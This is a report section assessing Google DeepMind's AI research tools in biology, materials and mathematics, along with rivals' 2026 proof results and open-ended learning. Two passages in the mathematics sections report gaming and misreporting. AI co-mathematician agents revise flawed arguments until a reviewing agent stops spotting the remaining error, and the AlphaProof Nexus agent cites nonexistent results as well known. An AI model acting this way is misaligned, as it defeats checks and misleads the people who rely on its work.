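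These are useful leads, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in people. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns specifically that when an AI system produces an idea ready for the laboratory, people can easily mistake it for a broader discovery.

### Drug targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, and doctors have few ways to treat it. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who led the study, said in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt, which already specified the area of biology and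 the experimental method.

The co-scientist suggested blocking three families of proteins: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz read the literature and chose two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, which had more published evidence in their favour. The researchers tested drugs against all five on tiny artificial livers grown from human stem cells. They added each drug with TGFβ, a protein that causes scarring, and measured how much scar tissue formed. They tested 25 drugs in total, including some for other targets.

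| Target | Chosen by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-scientist | Drug blocked scarring without harming the cells |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | All three drugs blocked scarring without harming the cells |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No reduction in scarring, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |

The most interesting drug was vorinostat, an already approved cancer treatment that blocks HDACs. TGFβ had changed how tightly the DNA was packed around 636 genes. Vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91%, and the BRD4 drug reduced it by 43%. Both drugs also helped healthy liver cells grow back.

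Two of the co-scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did, but five targets is a very small sample. If two of the five were always going to work and the targets had been split at random, the co-scientist would have had both 30% of the time. The comparison is also with only one scientist's choices.

Vorinostat was not a completely new idea either. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active in the laboratory and reduced liver damage and scarring in rodents. Peltz told Dolan that he had found only two papers that tested vorinostat, out of more than 180,000 on liver fibrosis. The co-scientist seems to have found a neglected lead, which is useful in a literature that size. The lead surprised Peltz even though he was writing a grant application in the same area.

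The treatment is still far from ready for patients. The artificial livers have no immune cells, which matter in real liver disease. The experiments also tested whether the drugs prevented scarring, whereas most patients already have scars by the time they see a doctor. Peltz said his laboratory was now testing whether vorinostat could reduce existing scarring.

### The bacterial test and the earlier paper

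The best-known test used a question whose answer only a few people knew. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each tail fits only certain bacteria. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which use phages to spread. Biologists had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in very different species and could not explain how they got there.

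José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had worked out the answer by experiment. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid and leaves the cell without a tail. Outside, it can pick up tails from phages that infect other species, which let it enter new kinds of bacteria. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team had held the results back because of a pending patent. Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that when Google asked the team to test its system, they realised they should give it the questions they had already explored.

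Researchers gave the co-scientist only published information and asked how cf-PICIs spread between species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the capsids interact with the tails of many different phages, matched the unpublished answer. The process took days, and Costa said the team had taken several years to reach the same conclusion by experiment.

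The main objection is that the team's earlier work already contained much of the answer. In 2023 Penadés's group published a paper explaining that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only their tails from phages. If the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, it is natural to guess that cf-PICIs reach more species by borrowing more kinds of tail. The co-scientist could not have had access to the unpublished results, but it could draw on the earlier work.

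The reply is that the last step was still missing. The microbiology blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* explains that the laboratory knew a "helper" phage supplied the tail. That alone would suggest a narrow range of hosts, which was what puzzled the team. The missing step was to realise that the capsids could attach to tails from other species' phages outside the cell. The team gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI's deep research tool, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and none of them suggested this.

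The reply is partly convincing, because if the answer had been obvious from the 2023 paper, one of the other systems would probably have found it. But the co-scientist had days to work on the problem and the others had minutes, so computing time may explain part of the difference. The comparison with the team's years of work is also misleading, because much of that time went into experiments to prove the mechanism, and the co-scientist did none of these. It combined published facts into a correct guess about a question that experts had chosen and knew how to pose.

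The other four hypotheses may prove a better test, since nobody knew the answers in advance. Penadés has said that all of them made sense and that his laboratory is now pursuing one it had never thought of. According to the more cautious blog post, some of the suggestions were less novel than others, and they read more like research directions than hypotheses precise enough for an experiment to refute.

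### Software that a computer can score

Google has had clearer success in the parts of science where a program can score the result. Aygün and colleagues, who published in Nature in 2026, built a system that writes what they call empirical software, which means programs designed to do as well as possible on a measurable score. One example is a program that forecasts hospital admissions, which researchers can check against actual admissions.

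A scientist supplies a description of the problem, the data and a way to score answers. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model keeps rewriting a program and the system scores each version. Here each new version is added to a tree as a branch from the program it revised. To choose which version to work on next, the system uses a rule adapted from the search in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. The rule favours programs with high scores but gives a bonus to those the system has rarely tried to improve, so it can return to an older program if the one it has been working on stops getting better.

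The researchers can also feed the system ideas from scientific papers, or ask it to combine two existing methods. They developed it on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model, and then tried it on research problems:

- In biology, it produced 40 methods for combining data on individual cells from different experiments that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard.
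- In epidemiology, it produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
- In mathematics, it wrote a program that correctly calculated 17 of 19 difficult integrals on which a standard software library had failed.

It also did well at predicting the activity of neurons in zebrafish, labelling satellite images and forecasting many kinds of time series.

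These results are easier to trust than an Elo rating because the scores came from data, but they still have limits. The COVID-19 models forecast a season that was already over, which is a weaker test than making public predictions as the disease spreads. A higher leaderboard score helps biologists only if the leaderboard measures what they need.

This system comes closer to doing AI research than any of Google's other science tools. Many of the programs it writes are machine learning models, and improving them means changing the design, retraining them and checking the result, much as researchers do with larger models.

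### GNoME and the trouble with counting discoveries

Google DeepMind's most heavily criticised claim about science concerned materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) presented GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most likely to be stable. The company compared this with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Other scientists had already made 736 of the crystals independently.

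In 2024, two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the crystals GNoME had proposed. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known substances, and many contained rare radioactive elements that would make them impractical. The chemists also objected to calling the compounds "materials", since a compound becomes a material only when it has a use, and GNoME does not predict uses.

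Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predictions that other scientists had confirmed. This is a fair defence of the network's accuracy, but it does not address the chemists' complaint, because those scientists made the crystals without GNoME's help, and a stable crystal can still be useless. GNoME gave chemists a long list of candidates, and they had no quick way to find the useful ones.

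### The bottleneck in testing

The co-scientist could leave biologists with a similar problem because, as Dolan points out, laboratories are too slow and expensive to test every promising idea. As AI makes hypotheses quicker to produce, later stages of research, such as testing and checking, may become the bottleneck.

Finding ideas faster may therefore not speed up discovery. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year will still test ten if AI gives it a hundred to choose from. It will discover more only if AI helps it choose better ones or makes the tests quicker.

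This makes the co-scientist's ranking of ideas more important than the number it can produce, and the ranking is the part with the least evidence behind it. Google is also working on the later stages. It has opened the co-scientist to individual researchers through its Hypothesis Generation tool, and Google's *Gemini for Science* describes working with scientific conferences to try out AI tools for peer review and checking results. Hassabis's more ambitious answer is a virtual cell, a simulation good enough for biologists to run most of their experiments on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. He told Manyika that he had dreamed of one for more than twenty years. AlphaFold 3, the company's latest step toward it, models how molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell involves long chains of such interactions.

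## Mathematics as the company's evidence that AI can discover

Mathematics is a good showcase for Google DeepMind because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, whereas biologists need a laboratory to test a hypothesis. A system can practise on millions of problems without a person grading its work, and outsiders can run the same check on the results. However, the check does not establish whether a theorem is new or valuable, and both questions have complicated the company's claims.

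### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A user states a theorem and then applies tactics, small programs that each carry out one step of the proof. After every step, Lean displays what is left to prove, and at the end it checks the whole argument back to the axioms. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing piece, so a proof is finished only when it contains no "sorry".

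*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how AlphaProof learned to do this. AlphaProof uses the basic method of AlphaZero, which became better than any human at Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero never ran out of practice because every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs a new statement each time, and people had written relatively few in Lean.

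The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Given an unfinished proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and builds a tree of possible proofs, focusing on the branches that the network rates as promising.

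AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. The score from that point on is then the score of the worst part:

*G* = min(*G*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>2</sub>, …, *G*<sub>k</sub>).

If one part takes 3 tactics and another takes 10, the score is −10 rather than −13.

In the main stage of training, AlphaProof worked through the 80 million statements and was randomly told to prove or disprove each one. The network learned from every proof and disproof that Lean accepted. This improved the search, which could then solve harder problems and give the network more to learn from. The process took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search. Earlier versions solved fewer, even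 with far longer searches.

For the hardest problems, the team added another round of training. AlphaProof generated variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learned from those until it could solve the original. On two sets of difficult problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one chip. The extra training took a lot of computation, including many TPU-days for some problems.

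AlphaProof is closer to self-improvement than AlphaEvolve in one respect. Its network improved by learning from its own verified proofs, without human grading, while AlphaEvolve leaves Gemini unchanged. But the network improved only at writing Lean proofs, which does not help anyone design or train the next AI model.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points, and students work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours.

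In July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the score as 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

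AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. It combines a language model, which suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, with a program that works out what follows from them. For this problem, the language model added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof.

The systems worked under different conditions from the students. People first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions by the contest's rules.

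A year later, most of these differences were gone. Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning, read the 2025 problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The result was officially certified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). An experimental OpenAI model got the same score, though former medallists, rather than the Olympiad, graded its proofs.

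Deep Think did better than AlphaProof without using Lean, so people had to read its proofs to check them. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was to find the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid in a particular way. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions that AlphaEvolve later found an optimal arrangement of the tiles. A full solution also needs a proof that no smaller number will do.

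### Sixty-seven problems for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve looks for constructions, mathematical objects that score well on some numerical measure, such as a dense packing of spheres. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports how it did on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Two Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper with the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. It fell short on others, and the team published those results too.

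The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve had to write a single program that worked for problems of every size. This was harder, but mathematicians could learn more from the result.

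Generaliser mode produced the most striking case, which also involved Deep Think and AlphaProof. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. The team studied a version in which space is a grid with *p* positions along each dimension, where *p* is prime, and a line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the other.

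In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think then worked out its size and proved that the formula was correct:

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8.

When *p* is 5, for example, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof translated Deep Think's proof into Lean. Three AI systems took the result from a first guess to a computer-checked proof, and people passed the work from one system to the next.

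The result was a small improvement. The formulas for the sizes of the best earlier sets have the same first two terms, so the new sets are only a few points smaller on a large grid. The process also failed on harder cases. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional set turned out to be close to one in an existing paper, which AlphaEvolve had not been given.

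Expert help made a large difference. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only fairly weak constructions. The researchers reran it after telling it how good a construction was possible, but not how to build one, and it eventually found several of that quality. In another case, AlphaEvolve produced a set too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. Tao's team simplified the idea by hand and got a better result than either AlphaEvolve or earlier mathematicians, which led to a separate paper.

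The team also compared an expensive language model with a much cheaper one. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many attempts but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. These results add to the limited evidence in the AlphaEvolve white paper that a better Gemini model improves AlphaEvolve, and they suggest that the advantage is greater on harder problems.

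*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve was best at finding results that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. The paper says it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Still, there seem to be plenty of results within reach. The 11 outside mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve in three months and have published several papers on what they found.

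### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. They range from famous questions to minor ones that hardly anyone has looked at. "Open" often means only that somebody looked for a published solution and found none. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten of these problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the ten problems.

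That December, Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems then marked as open. It used Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
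| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

More than two-thirds of the answers that people could grade were wrong, even though Aletheia had already checked them. Another 50 were correct but pointless, often because a misprint or an ambiguous term had made the problem trivial.

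Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia pointed to a published solution in five cases. In the other three it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier published one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of the problems, and another closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues found no sign of direct copying in Aletheia's reasoning, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the ideas in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

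The five new answers include two complete solutions and three partial ones. The experts on the team thought that none of them would make a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best concerns a sequence of whole numbers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Aletheia showed that if the sequence grows fast enough, the sum

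Σ 1/(*a*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n+1</sub>)

is irrational. Mathematicians and Gemini later extended this result into a full paper, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned the paper into 8,513 lines of Lean. Both that work and Liu credit Aletheia with four autonomous solutions instead of five. Feng and colleagues had warned that their own count was an upper limit.

The slowest part of the project was finding out whether the answers were new. The team once counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature and asked outside experts. Feng and colleagues argue that people who claim AI is speeding up science tend to describe the successes and leave out the time spent checking wrong answers and looking for earlier proofs. This criticism is more convincing because it comes from inside the company.

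Other laboratories have had the same trouble. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries on a community website that tracks AI work on Erdős problems. By the end of June 2026, the site listed at least 24 cases in which AI had produced an answer and somebody then found comparable work in the literature. A proof of problem 728 by Aristotle, a rival system, has a better claim to be new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls problem 728 the first Erdős problem that AI solved by itself with no earlier solution found, though a co-author of the Aletheia study says the proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

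### AlphaProof Nexus and the return to Lean

In May 2026 Google DeepMind returned to formal proofs, which people don't have to search for errors. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a set of agents that write proofs in Lean. The team ran the most advanced agent on 353 Erdős problems that people had already translated into Lean, and it solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each.

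The count of nine is slightly generous, because the solutions cover seven of Bloom's numbered problems, two of which have two parts, and two of the nine are for variants of the listed question. But some of the problems had attracted serious attention, and two had been open for 56 years.

One of the problems, which dates from 1996, concerns two sets of numbers. The first contains every number that has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, so it begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. The second is the same in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question is whether the totals made by adding a number from one set to a number from the other always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts, and the answer is no.

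The agent started with a Lean file that had "sorry" in place of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed the answer, sketched an argument and broke it into smaller claims. It passed these to AlphaProof, which proved all but one. Gemini split the remaining claim into three easier ones, which AlphaProof also proved. The most advanced agent also kept a database of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, and a cheaper Gemini model rated how promising they were.

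Lean caught the kinds of mistake that had taken up so much of the Aletheia graders' time. When the agent failed, it often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the original problem. It also relied on nonexistent results that it described as well known. In both cases the "sorry" was still there, so nobody could mistake the attempt for a proof.

But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what a mathematician intended. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent first proved a version that used the wrong definition of density. Experts corrected the statements, and the agent solved the corrected versions. The agent also solved a problem from Ben Green's well-known list using only real numbers, but Green then explained that the intended version allowed complex numbers. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent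 proved that it worked.

AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years and a conjecture about graphs that another computer program proposed in 1996.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested which parts of the system mattered. Surprisingly, a basic agent that let Gemini write Lean and read the error messages also solved all nine Erdős problems. The advanced agent was two to five times cheaper on two of them but more expensive on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did basic agents that used smaller Gemini models. The general-purpose model had become good enough to make most of the specialised components unnecessary.

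The test covered only problems that the advanced agent had already solved, so it might have missed some that only a simpler agent could solve. The price per solution also leaves out the cost of the 344 failures.

### A workbench for mathematicians

Google DeepMind's other main project of that month keeps mathematicians closely involved. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) argue that AI already solves problems so well that further gains there matter less than help with the rest of a mathematician's work. The user works out a research question with the system, which then sends groups of Gemini agents to search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs.

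An early user, the mathematician Marc Lackenby, asked the system about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of basic elements and rules, and the open question was whether every finite group has a description in which dropping any one rule makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, but one of its own reviewing agents marked it as flawed. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap, which established that every finite group has such a description.

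This is a good example of collaboration because the proof needed both the system's idea and Lackenby's repair. Other users found the system less helpful. Its agents also sometimes revise a flawed argument until the reviewing agent can no longer find the error that remains, a problem that Lean would prevent.

The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult research-style questions, which was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%. The comparison favours the new system because it had no limit on how much computing it could use.

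### What rivals proved in 2026

In early 2026 Google DeepMind was about level with OpenAI in research mathematics. In February eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, which used ten unpublished lemmas from their own work. Liu reports that most of Aletheia's assessors accepted six of its solutions, while experts judged about five of OpenAI's to be correct. In June the organisers released the results of a second round, in which ProofCouncil, the strongest of the four systems, solved six of ten new problems. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, ProofCouncil's developers include Gergely Bérczi, who also worked on AlphaProof Nexus.

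By then OpenAI had moved ahead with a result on one of Erdős's best-known problems. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a plane. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May, one day before the date on the AlphaProof Nexus paper, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved this, using methods from a distant part of number theory. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, without hesitation. Google DeepMind's own experts had said that none of Aletheia's five Erdős solutions would merit a paper.

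More famous problems followed. These are some of the main ones in Liu's history:

| Month in 2026 | Company | Result | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians |
| July | Anthropic | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions | Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean |
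| August | OpenAI | Ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Lean |
| September | OpenAI | Proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | Lean |
| November | Anthropic | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model, Claude. The Lean version of the proof is about 17 million lines long. None of the major results that Liu lists for May to November came from Google DeepMind.

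Some of the rivals' work has also raised questions about originality. Researchers suggested that key ideas in OpenAI's ten August results came from their own unpublished work, and credit for the September proof was disputed. Human involvement varied widely. Alpöge worked closely with Claude, whereas OpenAI used many agents for the fluid-flow proof.

### What is still distinctive about Google DeepMind's results

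The strongest evidence that AI can make mathematical discoveries now comes from other companies. Google DeepMind's results remain useful because its researchers published their failures in unusual detail. Aletheia gave new answers to fewer than 1% of the problems it tried, and AlphaProof Nexus solved about 2.5%. These figures no longer reflect what AI can do, but they provide a success rate, which a single famous proof does not. OpenAI followed with a comparable figure in October 2026, when it published 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, though about half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time.

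AlphaEvolve also produces something different from a proof. Its constructions are objects that mathematicians can take apart and improve, as Tao did.

The most important result for self-improvement is the comparison of agents in AlphaProof Nexus. After 80,000 TPU-days of special training, AlphaProof could not solve any of the nine Erdős problems alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them with little more than Lean's error messages, and the smaller Gemini models failed. This is better evidence than the AlphaEvolve white paper offered that improving Gemini also improves the systems built on it. For the process to be recursive, the discoveries would also have to make the next Gemini better, and a proof about sums in base 3 and base 4 does not obviously do that.

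## Open-ended learning as a route to superintelligence

AlphaProof became good at mathematics by practising on millions of problems, most of which began as questions people had written. Some Google DeepMind researchers have argued that human material of this kind will not take AI far beyond human level. They think a system that surpasses people at most things will have to keep finding new problems for itself and learning from the results. They call this property open-endedness, which roughly means that the system keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable.

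### Why human data might not be enough

Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, made this argument in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define superintelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. That is an easier standard than the one in *From AGI to ASI*, which compares AI with large organisations.

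Companies train large language models on a huge but fixed collection of text and images. Hughes and colleagues argue that good material may soon run out. They also doubt that more of it would be enough, because books and papers seldom fully record how people made the discoveries they describe. The best next experiment also depends on how the last one turned out, and a dataset collected in advance cannot adjust to that. Hughes and colleagues therefore take the scientific method as their model. Scientists make a guess from what they know, test it, record the result and use it to make the next guess.

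"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that nobody could efficiently assemble in advance a dataset sufficient for superintelligence. It does not rule out that such a dataset could exist, since any superintelligence will have learned from a finite amount of data.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can make AI competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of the important ones. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained only on the reasoning and expert answers of 300 years ago. It might have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and its training would have rewarded it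 for doing so. People got past Newton by running experiments whose results did not fit his theory.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, which learned mostly from proofs it had found itself, and AlphaGo is similar evidence. But both systems had an automatic test of success, while the argument is about AI in general.

### What counts as open-ended

In Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as game strategies, proofs or aircraft designs. An observer studies the artefacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artefact *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E denote the expected value.

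The system is novel if

∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

If the observer stops learning at some point, every later artefact is eventually followed by one that the observer would find even harder to predict.

The system is learnable if

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t*′ with *t* < *t*′ < *T*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is learnable if an observer gets better at predicting any given artefact by seeing more of the ones before it. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is also novel.

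The researchers give the example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose, for simplicity, that after reading *t* papers, the student predicts paper *T* with an error of ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. After two papers, the error is 3 for the fifth paper and 8 for the tenth. Later papers are harder to predict, so the sequence is novel. Once the student has read seven papers, the error for the tenth falls from 8 to 3, so the sequence is also learnable.

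A television that shows random static fails the test for open-endedness because it is not novel. The viewer gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. Repeatedly switching to a channel with a new, arbitrary kind of static would keep surprising the viewer, but that sequence also fails because it is not learnable, since the old channels do not help the viewer predict the next.

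A finite puzzle is not open-ended because it eventually runs out of surprises. A program learning noughts and crosses might surprise a child for an afternoon, but once the child knows the best reply to every position, no later game can be a surprise. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Wikipedia's articles on elliptic curve cryptography, which a determined reader could finish.

They think today's language models fail for the same reason. If a model learned everything from a fixed dataset, an observer who could model that dataset would eventually find nothing new in its answers. The model may still seem open-ended to a person, because nobody can remember enough of what it covers to stop finding its answers new.

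The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. This matters because the researchers' examples either keep to one narrow activity or eventually stop producing anything new.

### Systems that supply their own practice

AlphaGo passes the test for human experts. Its successive versions played moves that professionals thought improbable. People who studied those moves played better, but later versions could still beat them. However, AlphaGo could only play Go, and it did not explore even that game completely. Other researchers later found strategies that beat programs modelled on its successor, AlphaZero, and some of these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

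In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AdA, an agent that learns in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with about 25 billion possible tasks. The tasks differ in the layout of the world and the rules of the game. Training focused on the tasks AdA was likely to learn most from, so the tasks became harder as it improved. Over time AdA learned to do more and more tasks it had never practised, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

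After about a month of training, AdA's new abilities started to level off. A larger neural network and a larger set of tasks both made it more adaptable, but Hughes and colleagues conclude that AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended if its developers had trained it with ten times the computing power. Although there were 25 billion tasks, they were all variations on one kind of world. POET, an earlier system that evolved obstacle courses along with the agents that had to cross them, has a similar limit. It can produce only the kinds of terrain that its designers allowed for, and its progress will stop once the agents can cross all of them.

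Promptbreeder (2023) evolved prompts rather than tasks. A language model rewrote its instructions for answering a set of questions, and Promptbreeder kept the versions that led to better answers. The model also rewrote the instructions it used for rewriting. Hughes and colleagues cite Promptbreeder among several projects in which evolved prompts did far better than human-written ones. However, the language model stayed the same, and people supplied the questions. AlphaEvolve later evolved its own instructions too, but it is a narrow search for answers to problems that people set.

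World models address the problem with AdA more directly, because they could give agents much richer worlds to practise in. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including how it will respond to an agent's actions. Google DeepMind's world models are called Genie. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) presents the second version as a source of unlimited and varied training environments for future agents.

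Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first version to respond in real time. A user describes a world in words and then moves around in it as Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second. It produces each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so small mistakes can build up. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) called world models a key stepping stone to AGI because agents could train in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

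The Genie 3 team tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds, by giving it goals to pursue in several worlds that Genie 3 generated. Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goals. The test showed that an agent could act in generated worlds, a prerequisite for training there, but not that such training makes agents more capable. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that agents could perform only a limited range of actions, that worlds with several independent agents were hard to simulate, and that sessions could last only a few minutes.

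Google announced the latest version, Genie 4, on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. A Gemini model can also steer it through complicated events by breaking them into steps and monitoring the scene as it develops. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This appears to conflict with the company's earlier statement that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes. The comparison may be with Genie 3's visual memory, which went back about one minute. At launch only selected testers could use Genie 4, and Google planned to open it to some subscribers and developers within weeks.

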